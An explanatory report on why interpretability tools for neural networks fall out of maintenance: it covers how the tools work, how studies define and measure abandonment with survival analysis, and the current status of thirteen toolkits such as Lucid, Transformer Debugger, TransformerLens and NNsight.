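# Why interpretability tools are so often abandoned, and what that costs AI safety research

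## What are interpretability tools, and when does one count as abandoned?

Interpretability tools are software for recording, displaying or changing the internal computations of a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and most other current artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers use them to find out how a network arrives at its output, and part of that research aims to make AI safer. Many come from academics, students or small teams, who release them alongside a paper and stop updating them within a few years. How much that matters depends on what the tool did and why the updates stopped, since only some reasons cause problems for users.

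### What the tools do

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those mechanisms. The review's practical test for success is whether knowing the mechanisms lets someone control the network better or predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs. Safety researchers would like to use this knowledge to monitor a system for internal signs of dangerous behaviour, or to find and change the part responsible for a fault. In early 2025, the review judged that the field was a long way from most of these goals.

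Interpretability tools work with a language model's activations. The model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. An activation is one of these intermediate numbers, or an array of them. Activations are normally discarded, and the model returns only text. Researchers capture activations with a hook, which is code that they attach to a point inside the network and that runs whenever the computation reaches that point. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a hook can read, modify or replace activations without changing the model's own code.

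*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example of an intervention. The code loads Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers, and gives it the prompt "The truth is the". It attaches a hook that runs just before one step in layer 16. The hook takes the list of numbers for the last word of the prompt and sets three of them, at positions 394, 5490 and 8929, to 10. The rest of the network runs on the altered list, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines of code, the last of which removes the hook.

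Changing activations matters because recording them cannot establish cause. An activation may rise and fall with a behaviour without contributing to it. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) rerun a well-known case in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the model's preference for the right answer, Mary, over John. Three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, stand out in the recordings. At the end of the sentence, they place average weights of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46, out of a possible 1, on the correct name.

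That is only a correlation. Recordings alone can't show how changing the heads' outputs affects the score, so Bayat Makou and colleagues test this with activation patching. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, save one head's output, insert it at the same place in a run on the original sentence, and measure how far the score falls. Of all the heads in the model, these three lower the score most when patched. But when they replace the three heads' outputs with average values, the score barely changes, from 3.48 to 3.52, so the experiment does not show that the model needs them.

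Even a small model produces far more numbers than anyone can read, so some tools display them. *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (Nakauchi, 2026) covers CircuitsVis and BertViz, which draw the weights a model places on each earlier word, and Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse and share what they have found inside models. Much of what Neuronpedia displays comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an SAE, a small network, to split activations into parts that people may be able to interpret.

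A researcher can write all of this from scratch for each experiment, and for years many did. A shared library saves the next team that work, but the team then relies on someone else to maintain it.

### Three layers of scientific software

Konrad Hinsen, a computational scientist at the French research agency CNRS, described how such reliance builds up in *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017). He sorts scientific software into three layers, which rest on a fourth layer of general software such as operating systems and compilers. The top layer is project-specific code, the scripts and notebooks that produce a paper's results. Hardly anyone outside the project uses this code, and almost nobody maintains it after the project ends. The middle layer consists of tools for one field, which members of that field mostly write for each other. The lowest scientific layer is infrastructure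 that many disciplines share, such as NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

Interpretability software fits the scheme fairly well. The scripts behind a single paper's figures belong at the top. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of many open language models, is a tool for one field. The Transformers library, a collection of model code from the company Hugging Face, is shared infrastructure, and most open interpretability tools depend on it. It changes more than the libraries Hinsen had in mind, whose job stays the same for decades, because it has to support new model designs as they appear.

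Methods can also move down the software stack, as activation patching did. It began as code for particular papers and is now a standard function in general libraries. Hinsen expects the same of any method that proves widely useful, so a method can stay in use even if a paper's original scripts are abandoned.

Software in each layer needs the layers beneath it to run, and programmers call the software that a program needs its dependencies. A change low in the stack can therefore stop a program higher up from working even if nobody has touched that program. This is usually called software rot. Hinsen prefers "software collapse", and in a later article, *Dealing With Software Collapse*, he compares it to an earthquake destroying a house, whereas "rot" suggests fungus spoiling food. If the trouble comes from below, age alone doesn't break a tool, and an untouched tool will keep working for anyone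 who can preserve the old versions of everything under it, including the hardware.

### Inactive, archived, broken, superseded, finished

Most of these tools are stored in repositories, usually on GitHub. A repository is an online folder that holds a program's code and a record of its changes, each of which is called a commit. Commits are dated and easy to count, so research on the lifespan of software generally starts with them.

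Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, call a project inactive when its main branch has gone 180 days without a commit. They add that an inactive project may still be usable and that its developers may return.

Archiving, by contrast, is a deliberate choice by the owner. According to GitHub's *Archiving repositories*, it makes the repository read-only and indicates that active maintenance has ended. Nobody can then add code or report a fault there, but anyone can still copy the program and run it, and the owner can reverse the decision. Archiving is often better for users than inactivity, even though it sounds worse, because they at least know that maintenance has ended. DSACMS's *Archiving Repositories*, a guide for US federal software projects, says that archiving "is not a failure, and it is not a bad thing".

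Whether a tool is broken is a separate question from whether it is inactive. A tool is broken if it fails to run, or gives wrong results, with the versions of its dependencies that people now use. An inactive tool may still work perfectly, while an actively developed one may be temporarily broken because a dependency changed and the maintainer, the person who repairs, updates and releases the tool, has not caught up. *Lifecycle*, the guide to a set of standard labels for repositories, therefore treats usability and support separately.

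The same guide labels a project "Moved" when its current version lives in another repository. A tool can be superseded in this way or when its users switch to a rival. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey of developers who had archived their projects, in which the two most common reasons were that an alternative had overtaken the project or that it had evolved into a successor. Users then lose little if they can switch, but a paper's old scripts still call the old tool by name until someone updates them.

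Some software gets few updates because it is "feature complete", meaning it does what its authors intended and needs few changes. But an interpretability tool that is complete for one model can still be useless for the next.

"Abandoned" should mean that nobody maintains the tool any more, so faults and incompatibilities go unrepaired. No field in a repository records this, so studies mostly infer it from inactivity. That inference can be wrong in either direction. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) observe in *Beyond the Grave* that a quiet scientific project may be dead or may just be between papers or grants. An abandoned tool can also look active, because programs that automatically update dependencies can keep adding commits to a repository that no person has opened for a year.

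### How the cut-off decides the verdict

Suppose a tool received its last commit on 1 January 2025. Under the 180-day rule, a researcher would count it as active on 1 June, 151 days later, but inactive on 1 August, 212 days later, even though the tool had not changed between those dates. With a one-year cut-off it would count as active on both dates, and with a two-year cut-off it would count as active until the start of 2027.

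People use all of these cut-offs. Six months is common in research on scientific software, and *Beyond the Grave* lists earlier studies of other software that waited one year or two. Under its *Policy for Archiving Repositories*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs automatically archives repositories after 365 days without activity, but first gives the owners at least 30 days' notice to object. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (2026) calls a project dormant after twelve months without commits. It also has a middle category, "maintenance", for projects with fewer than a quarter as many commits in the past year as in their busiest twelve months. A project with 200 commits in its busiest year and 40 in the past year would be in "maintenance", even if it needed no more work than that.

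The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many projects count as abandoned. When Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus raised it from one month to 36 for a collection of 18,030 scientific projects, the number counted as abandoned fell from all 18,030 to 8,010. A percentage of "abandoned" tools therefore means little without its cut-off. Comparisons between groups of projects seem to depend less on it. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) tried cut-offs of up to 24 months in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, a study of which kinds of project last longer, and their findings did not change in substance.

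### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Counting active and inactive tools on a single day does not show how long tools last. Averaging their lifespans does not work either, because a tool that is still active does not have a final lifespan yet. Its record ends on the day the researcher collects the data, so statisticians call it right-censored. Studies therefore estimate a survival curve, which gives the share of projects still active at each age, using each tool's data up to the point where its record ends.

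In a sample of five tools, three become inactive, at ages 1, 2 and 4 years, and two are still active when last observed, at ages 3 and 5. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes through the ages in order. Whenever a tool becomes inactive, the estimator multiplies its running estimate of the share of tools still active by the fraction of tools under observation at that age that stayed active past it.

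| Age (years) | Event | Tools under observation just before | Fraction getting past this age | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One tool becomes inactive | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | One tool becomes inactive | 4 | 3/4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 3 | An active tool's record ends | 3 | no change | 0.6 |
| 4 | One tool becomes inactive | 2 | 1/2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 5 | An active tool's record ends | 1 | no change | 0.3 |

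In symbols, S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n), where the product runs over every age up to t at which some tool became inactive, d is the number of tools that became inactive at that age, and n is the number under observation just before it. The tool last seen at age 3 counts toward the estimates for years 1 and 2, then leaves the calculation without being counted as inactive.

The median lifespan is the age at which the curve first falls to one half or below, here 4 years. Averaging only the three abandoned tools gives 2.3 years, which is too low because it leaves out the two that had not been abandoned by the last look. Counting those two as abandoned on the day of the last look raises the average only to 3 years. Some studies, including the 2025 one by Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, instead report a restricted mean, which is the area under the curve up to a fixed age. For the five tools over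 five years, that is 1 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.3 years.

The method assumes that tools whose records end early would have been abandoned at the same rate as others of their age. It also treats inactivity as final, so a tool that becomes active again after a long gap still counts as abandoned. In small samples, a single tool can sharply change the right-hand end of the curve. In the example, the curve drops from 0.6 to 0.3 when one of the two tools still under observation is abandoned.

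Studies often compare kinds of project using a hazard ratio, which is the factor by which a characteristic, such as a larger team, multiplies the rate at which active projects become inactive. A ratio of 0.5 means that projects with the characteristic become inactive at half the rate of otherwise similar projects without it.

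## How long does research software last?

Published estimates range from 15 days to almost eight years, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some included every folder of code that came with a paper, while others first discarded anything small or short-lived. Nobody seems to have measured interpretability tools as a group, so the closest evidence comes from scientific software in general and from two kinds of tool for testing AI models.

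### The largest survey

The 2025 paper by Malviya Thakur and colleagues covers 18,247 scientific projects from World of Code, an archive of nearly all public software, which held about 131 million separate projects in 2023. To be considered, a project needed at least ten files, more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. It also needed a commit after November 2018 and a README, the text file that introduces a repository. About 350,000 projects met these criteria.

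Using the projects' READMEs, GPT-3.5 then picked out likely scientific software, and GPT-4 sorted it by field and layer. The final catalogue contains only projects that GPT-4 placed in one of 13 scientific and technical fields and one of Hinsen's three scientific layers. Human raters who checked 468 projects mostly agreed with GPT-4, but GPT-4 identified only 40% of the projects that they classed as computer science. In a pilot, machine learning projects had caused most of the disagreement among the raters themselves, because such projects can belong to several fields.

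When Malviya Thakur and colleagues collected their data, 11,631 of the projects, or 64%, had gone six months without a commit. Projects survived a mean of 6.44 years within a 15-year window. Mathematics projects lasted the longest, at 7.91 years, and computer science projects the shortest, at 5.74.

The layers differed more than the fields did. A reanalysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025), gives each layer a half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining projects to become inactive.

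| Layer | Share of projects | Mean survival (years, within 15) | Half-life after the first year | Projects that others depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for one publication | 10% | 3.94 | just over 2 years | 11% |
| Tools for one field | 73.5% | 6.52 | about 4.5 years | 26% |
| Scientific infrastructure | 16.5% | 7.44 | about 6 years | 37% |

About 29% of the surviving projects become inactive each year if the half-life is two years, and about 11% do if it is six years.

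These figures all describe projects that had already done well. Only 3% became inactive in their first year, which is unsurprising because a project needed more than six months of steady work to enter the sample. Of the 227,820 projects listed on Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code, 8,547 (less than 4%) met the size and activity criteria.

Malviya Thakur and colleagues set the bar this high because they wanted to study software that people intended to maintain. They argue that losing a core mathematical library threatens science more than losing one paper's scripts. That choice is fair for their question, but it means the 6.44-year figure applies to established team projects, and a student's newly released interpretability tool may never become one.

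### What goes with a longer life

The same paper estimates hazard ratios, in which a value below 1 goes with a longer life.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, compared with code for one publication | 0.55 |
| Tool for one field, compared with code for one publication | 0.66 |
| More projects that depend on it | 0.78 |
| More core authors | 0.80 |
| A core author with a government (.gov) email address | 0.86 |
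| A README that mentions a paper or funding | 0.90 |
| A core author with a university (.edu) email address | 1.08 |
| A later start year | 1.86 |

Infrastructure projects became inactive at a little over half the rate of comparable publication code, even after adjusting for the number of projects that depended on them.

These ratios don't show what causes some projects to last longer. Dependent projects may give maintainers a reason to continue, but people also choose to depend on tools that are already well maintained. A project that survives for ten years also has more time to gain core authors and dependents than one that stops after two.

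The result for universities is weaker than it sounds, because the increase is only 8% and a .edu address is a crude sign of academic involvement. It misses most universities outside the United States and any student who commits from a private account. The result does fit Malviya Thakur and colleagues' explanation that academic commitments are often short or cyclical.

The link between start year and lifespan needs the most caution. The study's filter would produce some of the effect, which the study suggests may reflect a drastic change in open-source culture that makes newer projects die sooner. The sample includes only projects with a commit after November 2018. A project that began in 2008 had to last ten years to qualify, while one that began in early 2018 needed less than a year. Old projects that died young are therefore missing, which makes old projects look longer-lived than they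 were. Unless the analysis corrects for this, it exaggerates the gap between old and new projects and probably raises the overall mean lifespan.

### Do scientific projects outlive other software?

The main result of the 2025 paper whose title includes "Than One Might Think!" is that scientific projects became inactive at a slightly lower rate than comparable non-scientific ones, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. This seems to undercut the idea that researchers abandon their software unusually often.

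Malviya Thakur and colleagues sorted the scientific projects into 48 groups by number of commits (four ranges), number of authors (four) and start date (three). For each scientific project, they randomly drew two non-scientific projects from the same ranges, 36,494 in all. For example, a scientific project with 1,000 commits, 30 authors and a 2017 start would have been matched with two non-scientific projects that had 750 to 1,800 commits, 25 to 60 authors and a start between 2016 and 2018.

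The matching is necessary because most public repositories are tiny, and almost any established project would look long-lived compared with a random sample of them. The remaining difference is modest. If half of the non-scientific projects were still active at a given age, a hazard ratio of 0.92 implies that about 53% of otherwise similar scientific projects would be too.

Even that small advantage might come from differences in how the two groups work. Lifespan here runs from the first commit to the last, and the matched projects have similar numbers of commits. Suppose two teams each make 1,000 commits and then stop. If the scientists make 20 a month and the other team 40, the scientific project lasts 50 months and the other 25. The matching can't rule this out, and Malviya Thakur and colleagues list project goals, maintenance practices and changing research priorities among the things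 they did not match. Popularity is a less likely explanation, because their model already includes the number of copies that other people make of a repository, which tracks its number of GitHub stars (bookmarks by users).

The result is some evidence against the popular explanation that research software is short-lived because scientists wrote it. It doesn't show that research software lasts, since nearly two thirds of the scientific projects were inactive. The authors also warn against extending the finding to smaller or individually developed projects, and many interpretability tools begin that way.

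### Quiet projects that come back

Any single count of "dead" projects is too high, because some inactive projects are later revived. In their 2026 follow-up, *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur and colleagues applied the six-month rule again, slightly later, and counted 12,570 projects as abandoned. Almost a quarter of these (2,984) later received new commits.

Most of the revived projects did not fully recover, though. Student coders examined 750 of the 2,984 projects in detail. About 28% had recovered properly, with more than 100 commits after the gap and work still continuing. Another 32% had picked up for a while and then declined again. In 11.5%, the revival consisted of five or fewer commits, or of only automatic updates. The coded projects were also much better known, with a median of 170 stars against 9 for abandoned projects in general, so real recoveries are probably less common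 among obscure tools.

Gaps in activity were typically shorter in projects that recovered properly (three months) than in those that did not (nine months). However, 36 projects came back after gaps of more than a year, and all of them were active when the coders checked them in 2025.

The coders also tried to determine why each project had gone quiet. For 341 of the 649 projects with a real gap, the repository did not contain enough evidence. Of the remaining 308 projects, 156 had paused after a stable release or planned milestone, 91 had lost their maintainer, and only 29 had stopped because a paper or thesis was complete. This complicates the usual account that researchers abandon their code once they publish. But the sample consists of projects that later showed some sign of activity, so it mostly excludes code abandoned for good after publication.

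### Fifteen days or five years?

Surveys that include small repositories give much shorter lifespans. For *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019), Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues collected more than 5,000 repositories by looking for links between papers and code. They searched in three ways and got very different results.

| How they found the repository | Repositories | Main subjects | Median lifespan | Active in the past year |
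|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains the permanent identifier of a paper | 1,204 | Computational science, especially life sciences | 15 days | about half |
| A paper in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, mentions it | 1,091 | Software engineering, information systems | 5 years | about half |
| A paper on the preprint server arXiv mentions it | 2,872 | Computer science, mainly AI | 8 months | 75% |

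The 15-day figure comes largely from code that researchers uploaded once and then left. The software for a 2014 genetics paper, for example, received all its commits on 5 September of that year. A third of the repositories in this group had a lifespan of less than a day. Hasselbring and colleagues suspect that many scientists develop their code in private, publish a copy with the paper, and then continue in private, if at all. If so, the 15 days measure how long the public copy changed, and people may have worked on the software for much longer.

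The five-year figure has a different origin, since a paper that mentions a repository may be naming software that its authors only used. Hasselbring and colleagues give the example of a performance study of Guava, a set of Google programming libraries that the study's authors had no part in writing. Hasselbring's team suspects that many of the long-lived repositories are commercial frameworks maintained by paid employees. The contrast between 15 days and five years is therefore very weak evidence that computer scientists maintain their own research code better than biologists do.

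The third group is the most relevant to interpretability because it consists mainly of code that AI papers mention. Its median lifespan of eight months underestimates how long such code lasts. Three quarters of the repositories had been active within the past year, so many had not yet been abandoned, but Hasselbring and colleagues used each repository's lifespan so far instead of estimating a survival curve. The group also mixes code that the papers' authors wrote with software that they only used.

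*An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (Zhang, 2019) gives a better idea of what the 300-commit filter leaves out. It examined 1,798 repositories of code that accompanied AI papers. Of these, 44% had fewer than ten commits, far below the larger study's threshold, and only 20% had received a commit in the previous 90 days. Zhang considers these figures optimistic because some repositories had been public for only a short time. The survey is almost eight years old, so it can't show how AI researchers behave today.

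### Fairness tools

Two studies are closer to interpretability because they cover software for examining AI models. The first, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), looked at tools that check whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others and sometimes help correct this. It found that 53% of these projects became inactive within their first three years. At the time of data collection, 32.2% of the tools were active, 62.7% were inactive and 5.1% were archived.

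The percentages are less exact than they look. Mim and colleagues give their sample size as 50 in the abstract and as 61 or 62 elsewhere. Their three percentages fit none of these totals, but they match a sample of 59 tools exactly (19 active, 37 inactive and 3 archived). A classifier trained on 1,003 other repositories assigned the labels using features such as commits, contributors and reported problems, so "inactive" has a slightly different meaning here than under a fixed six-month rule.

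Mim and colleagues also did not estimate a survival curve, so if their total includes active tools less than three years old, the true share that becomes inactive within three years is higher than 53%.

Industry produced 43% of the tools, academics 40% and individuals 17%. Mim and colleagues describe the projects from industry and other non-academic organisations as the most stable, and these also attracted the most proposed code changes. Well-known examples include IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox. Some academic and individual projects also kept going, at a lower level. If company backing made the difference, a field with fewer company-backed tools might do worse than fairness has.

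### Robustness tools

Robustness tools test whether a model still works when its input changes, often because someone has altered the input to fool it. Owotogbe and colleagues started with 11 such tools from an earlier review, then searched GitHub for more using 43 search terms. They found 334 candidates and kept 17, rejecting tutorials, collections of loose scripts and code that only reproduced the results of one paper.

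The final 28 tools are all reusable software, but they did not have to be large or active. One of them, DEEPSEC, has only five commits. The sample therefore resembles the range of interpretability tools more closely than the established projects in the large survey do, although it still leaves out the scripts that come with most papers.

On 21 January 2026, five of the tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. CleverHans, a library for attacking models in order to test them, was the most popular tool in the study, with more than 6,400 stars, but its last commit was in 2023. Over the previous two years, the typical active tool had seven contributors and 144 commits, while the typical inactive tool had no contributors or commits.

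Owotogbe and colleagues then estimated a survival curve for the 27 tools that were not archived. In their main figures, the median time to inactivity is 40.6 months, and 30% of tools are still active at five years. But the same section of the paper also includes a second set of figures that is inconsistent with these.

| Estimate | Main figures | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to inactivity | 40.6 months | 34.7 months |
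| Still active after one year | 92.4% | 85.7% |
| Still active after five years | 30.4% | 25.5% |

The two medians differ by 5.9 months, or almost exactly 180 days. Under the stated method, a tool's active life ends 180 days after its last commit, when it first meets the definition of inactive. The second set of figures probably comes from a calculation that ended active life at the last commit itself. That calculation may also have included the archived tool, since 85.7% is 24 out of 28.

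The choice of figures makes little difference. On either set, the median tool remained active for roughly three years, and between a quarter and a third of tools reached five. The small sample is a bigger concern. With 27 tools, each one accounts for almost four percentage points at the start of the curve and for more as others drop out. Owotogbe and colleagues advise caution about results beyond five years, when very few tools remain.

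### What carries over to interpretability tools

A search found no survival study of interpretability tools. The closest data is in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which compares packages for explaining predictive models in the programming language R. It lists when each package first appeared and was last updated, but doesn't estimate how long such packages last. It also predates today's language models and most of the software for looking inside them.

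Robustness tools are the best stand-in for interpretability tools. Academics wrote 79% of the 28 in the study, and 20 had an accompanying paper. Like interpretability tools, they have to keep up with changes in machine learning frameworks and new methods in their own field. About three years is therefore a reasonable first guess for the median lifespan of interpretability tools released for others to use. In the fairness study, just over half of the tools were inactive within three years, which suggests a similar median even though a larger share were industry projects.

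That guess should not be applied to every kind of tool. Code written for a single paper probably stays active for a much shorter time, often weeks or months. A general library that many projects depend on is more like infrastructure, which became inactive at about half the rate of publication code in the large survey. In a field with a few shared libraries and many small releases, the median lifespan could be short even if most users relied on software that was still active. Estimating how much work is at risk would require weighting each tool by its use, which none of these studies does.

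Some features of interpretability tools might shorten their lives further. Many are recent and come from academics, and both traits were associated with earlier inactivity in the large survey, though only weakly after accounting for problems with those two measures. The tools also depend heavily on other people's code. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* reports a hazard ratio of 1.12 for projects that take more of their packages from elsewhere, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors at once.

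Interpretability tools may take more work to maintain than robustness tools because they need access to a model's internals. A robustness tool can often just alter the inputs and check the outputs, while an interpretability tool has to find particular parts of the network. *nnterp* (2025) explains that each model architecture in the Transformers library has its own internal structure and its own names for the parts. Supporting a new architecture can therefore require new code even if the method of analysis stays the same. This extra work could exhaust maintainers sooner, but it could also produce regular commits that make interpretability tools look more active than robustness tools. Existing studies can't show which effect is stronger.

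A direct study couldn't yet settle the question for the current generation of tools either. TransformerLens dates from 2022, and the papers on two other general libraries, NNsight and pyvene, appeared in 2024. In December 2026, all three were less than five years old. The large survey's data end in 2023, before the NNsight and pyvene papers were published. A researcher could already use public commit records to estimate survival over two or three years, but would need to take the list of tools from old papers, because a current directory is likely to omit abandoned ones.

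## Which interpretability toolkits have lapsed, and which have survived?

Of 13 well-known interpretability toolkits, seven were active and six had lapsed under the 180-day rule, as of their latest public record. The 13 are a chosen list of familiar names, not a random sample, so these counts don't estimate how often such tools survive. Four of the six lapsed tools came from Google, OpenAI or Meta. Two of these, Lucid and Transformer Debugger, lapsed in very different ways.

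### Lucid, Microscope and Lucent

Lucid draws pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make a chosen neuron, a single unit of the network, more active. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which announced Lucid in March 2018, gives the example of a neuron that detects floppy ears. Researchers could also see how much that neuron raised the probability the network assigned to "Labrador retriever".

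Google published Lucid without promising to support it. In Lucid's README, the maintainers describe the library as research code, not an official Google product, and say they are volunteers who cannot provide much technical support. Lucid also needed the first version of TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, and according to the README it does not support TensorFlow 2.

Lucid's tutorials ran in Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser, and for a while users could switch Colab back to TensorFlow 1 by adding one line. Google later removed that option, so the tutorials no longer run there as written. At least one user has since published a modified copy of Lucid that works with TensorFlow 2.

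Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists Lucid's repository as archived, with a creation date of 25 January 2018 and a last change just over five years later, on 6 February 2023. The last release, version 0.3.10, came out more than a year before that change, since Ecosyste.ms' *lucid* lists it as over four years old in September 2025. It was still the current version in November 2026, according to *lucid 0.3.10* on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. A few people still use the library, which had 398 downloads in one month of 2025 and was a listed dependency of 126 repositories.

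OpenAI helped maintain Lucid and used it to build Microscope, a public website that KDnuggets covered in *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (April 2020). Microscope displayed Lucid's pictures for every neuron in the important layers of eight or nine vision models (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron had its own web address. If a researcher claimed that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, readers could open the pages for all three neurons and judge for themselves.

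OpenAI said this cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. It also spared other researchers from drawing every neuron themselves, which can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques "in the coming months".

Anyone with a copy of Lucid can try to run it after its maintainers leave, but Microscope is a website, and links to it work only as long as OpenAI hosts the pages. Rebuilding the site independently would mean regenerating its images with either Lucid on an old version of TensorFlow or a replacement for Lucid.

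A replacement for Lucid appeared about a month after Microscope. Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid to PyTorch, the rival framework that most interpretability researchers now use, and called the result Lucent. Its repository dates from 9 May 2020. Tom Lieberum later developed Lucent further and wrote documentation for it. piwheels lists nine releases of the *torch-lucent* package between 21 May 2020 and 1 May 2021, and none after that.

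Lucent's current state is less clear. Ecosyste.ms records a change on 21 March 2025, almost four years after the last release. In July 2026, Lucent's documentation still described the project as "under active development". But a user who copied the project to repair it wrote in the copy's README, GitHub's *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, that the original "seems to be abandoned". The user said that Lucent no longer worked with Colab's default libraries, apparently because of newer versions of PyTorch and of kornia, an image-processing library. The complaint is undated and may predate the March 2025 change.

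Lucid has lapsed, and its method survives only because volunteers rewrote the code. Lucent removed the dependence on TensorFlow 1 but then had similar problems with PyTorch.

### Transformer Debugger

Transformer Debugger was active for a much shorter time. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, announced it on 12 March 2024 (*Transformer Debugger*, 2024). The tool helps researchers investigate why a small language model produced one word instead of another, and they can start exploring before writing any code.

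It identifies the neurons, attention heads and SAE parts that contributed to the choice, and shows automatically generated explanations of what activates each one. A user can also change an activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. OpenAI released the web interface with a server to run the model, a small library for GPT-2 models, and collections of the text that most strongly activated each component.

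According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository was created the day before the announcement and last changed 84 days after it, on 4 June 2024. It had no further changes, so it became inactive under the 180-day rule on 1 December 2024. In April 2025 it had 4,075 stars and OpenAI had not archived it. Another catalogue, SourcePulse, is consistent with this history. In February 2026 its page *transformer-debugger by openai* dated the last commit "1 year ago" and showed that nobody had reported a problem or proposed a change in the previous 30 days.

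None of these records includes a reason. The README credits 11 people, so the project did not start with a lone volunteer. It may have been a one-off research release, since the README contains no plan for future versions. The tool might still be adequate for studying GPT-2, but its server also fetches data from OpenAI's online storage, so a copy of the code alone may not be enough to keep the whole tool working.

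OpenAI's earlier repository, automated-interpretability, has also lapsed. It holds code and data for using one language model to explain the neurons of another. In February 2026, SourcePulse listed its last update as two years old, but SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg*, from April 2026, listed it as one year old. These ages conflict, but either would make the repository inactive.

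### Thirteen toolkits

The strongest evidence that someone is maintaining a tool is a recent, dated change to its code. A mirror of the TransformerLens repository on GitCode, a Chinese hosting service, contained a change from about 12 August 2026 (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*). The evidence for NNsight is more recent, as PyPI's *nnsight* shows a signature dated 23 November 2026 on version 0.8.4.

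Release dates are weaker evidence than commits, because developers can keep working for months between releases. Captum is a collection of methods for tracing a PyTorch model's predictions back to its inputs or internal parts. According to piwheels' *captum*, each of its last four releases came more than 180 days after the one before, and the longest gap was 478 days. Applying the 180-day rule to releases instead of commits would have classified Captum as inactive four times since 2022, but another release followed each time. The lack of a listed release since 17 April 2026 therefore doesn't show that work has stopped.

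The same applies to SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Its release page, Lundberg's *shap 0.51.0* (2026), is dated 4 March 2026. SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, had reached version 6.43.0 by early May 2026, according to DepScope's *sae-lens*. It had gone through 239 versions in about 25 months, roughly one every three days, so a sudden stop seems unlikely.

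Some catalogues give only a rounded age for a tool's last update. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool by facebookresearch* listed the last commit to Meta's LLM Transparency Tool, a web interface for tracing information through a language model, as "1 year ago". Ecosyste.ms' *Topic*, a listing from November 2025, shows that pyvene had last changed three months earlier and graphpatch, a library for activation patching, nine months earlier. Ecosyste.ms' *lime* gives "almost 2 years ago" for LIME, which explains single predictions by fitting a simpler model around them.

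LIME and SHAP work mainly from a model's inputs and outputs, so they barely fit the definition of an interpretability tool. The table includes them because they are among the oldest and most widely used packages for explaining models. Each row gives the tool's status as of the date of the record, not December 2026.

| Tool | Owner | First public version | Latest known change | Date of record | Status then | Source |
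|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Personal account | March 2016 | About 2024 | 2026 | Inactive | Ecosyste.ms |
| SHAP | Project's own account | 2017 (paper) | 4 March 2026 | March 2026 | Active | Lundberg |
| Lucid | Google | March 2018 | 6 February 2023 | January 2025 | Archived; Lucent is a PyTorch version | Ecosyste.ms |
| Captum | PyTorch project | September 2019 | 17 April 2026 | April 2026 | Active | piwheels |
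| Lucent | Personal account | May 2020 | 21 March 2025 | April 2025 | Active | Ecosyste.ms |
| TransformerLens | Project's own account | December 2022 | About 12 August 2026 | September 2026 | Active | GitCode |
| automated-interpretability | OpenAI | 2023 or early 2024 | By April 2025 | April 2026 | Inactive | SourcePulse |
| NNsight | NDIF, a research computing project | About October 2023 | 23 November 2026 | November 2026 | Active | PyPI |
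| pyvene | Stanford NLP | 2024 (paper) | About August 2025 | August 2025 | Active | Ecosyste.ms |
| LLM Transparency Tool | Meta | By May 2024 | By May 2025 | May 2026 | Inactive | SourcePulse |
| Transformer Debugger | OpenAI | March 2024 | 4 June 2024 | February 2026 | Inactive | Ecosyste.ms, SourcePulse |
| SAELens | Decode Research | April 2024 | By early May 2026 | May 2026 | Active | DepScope |
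| graphpatch | Personal account | By February 2025 | About February 2025 | September 2025 | Inactive | Ecosyste.ms |

As of 5 December 2026, only TransformerLens and NNsight were known to have changed in the previous 180 days. SHAP, Captum and SAELens all had releases that spring and are probably still active. The records for pyvene and Lucent date from 2025, so they are poor evidence of either project's current status.

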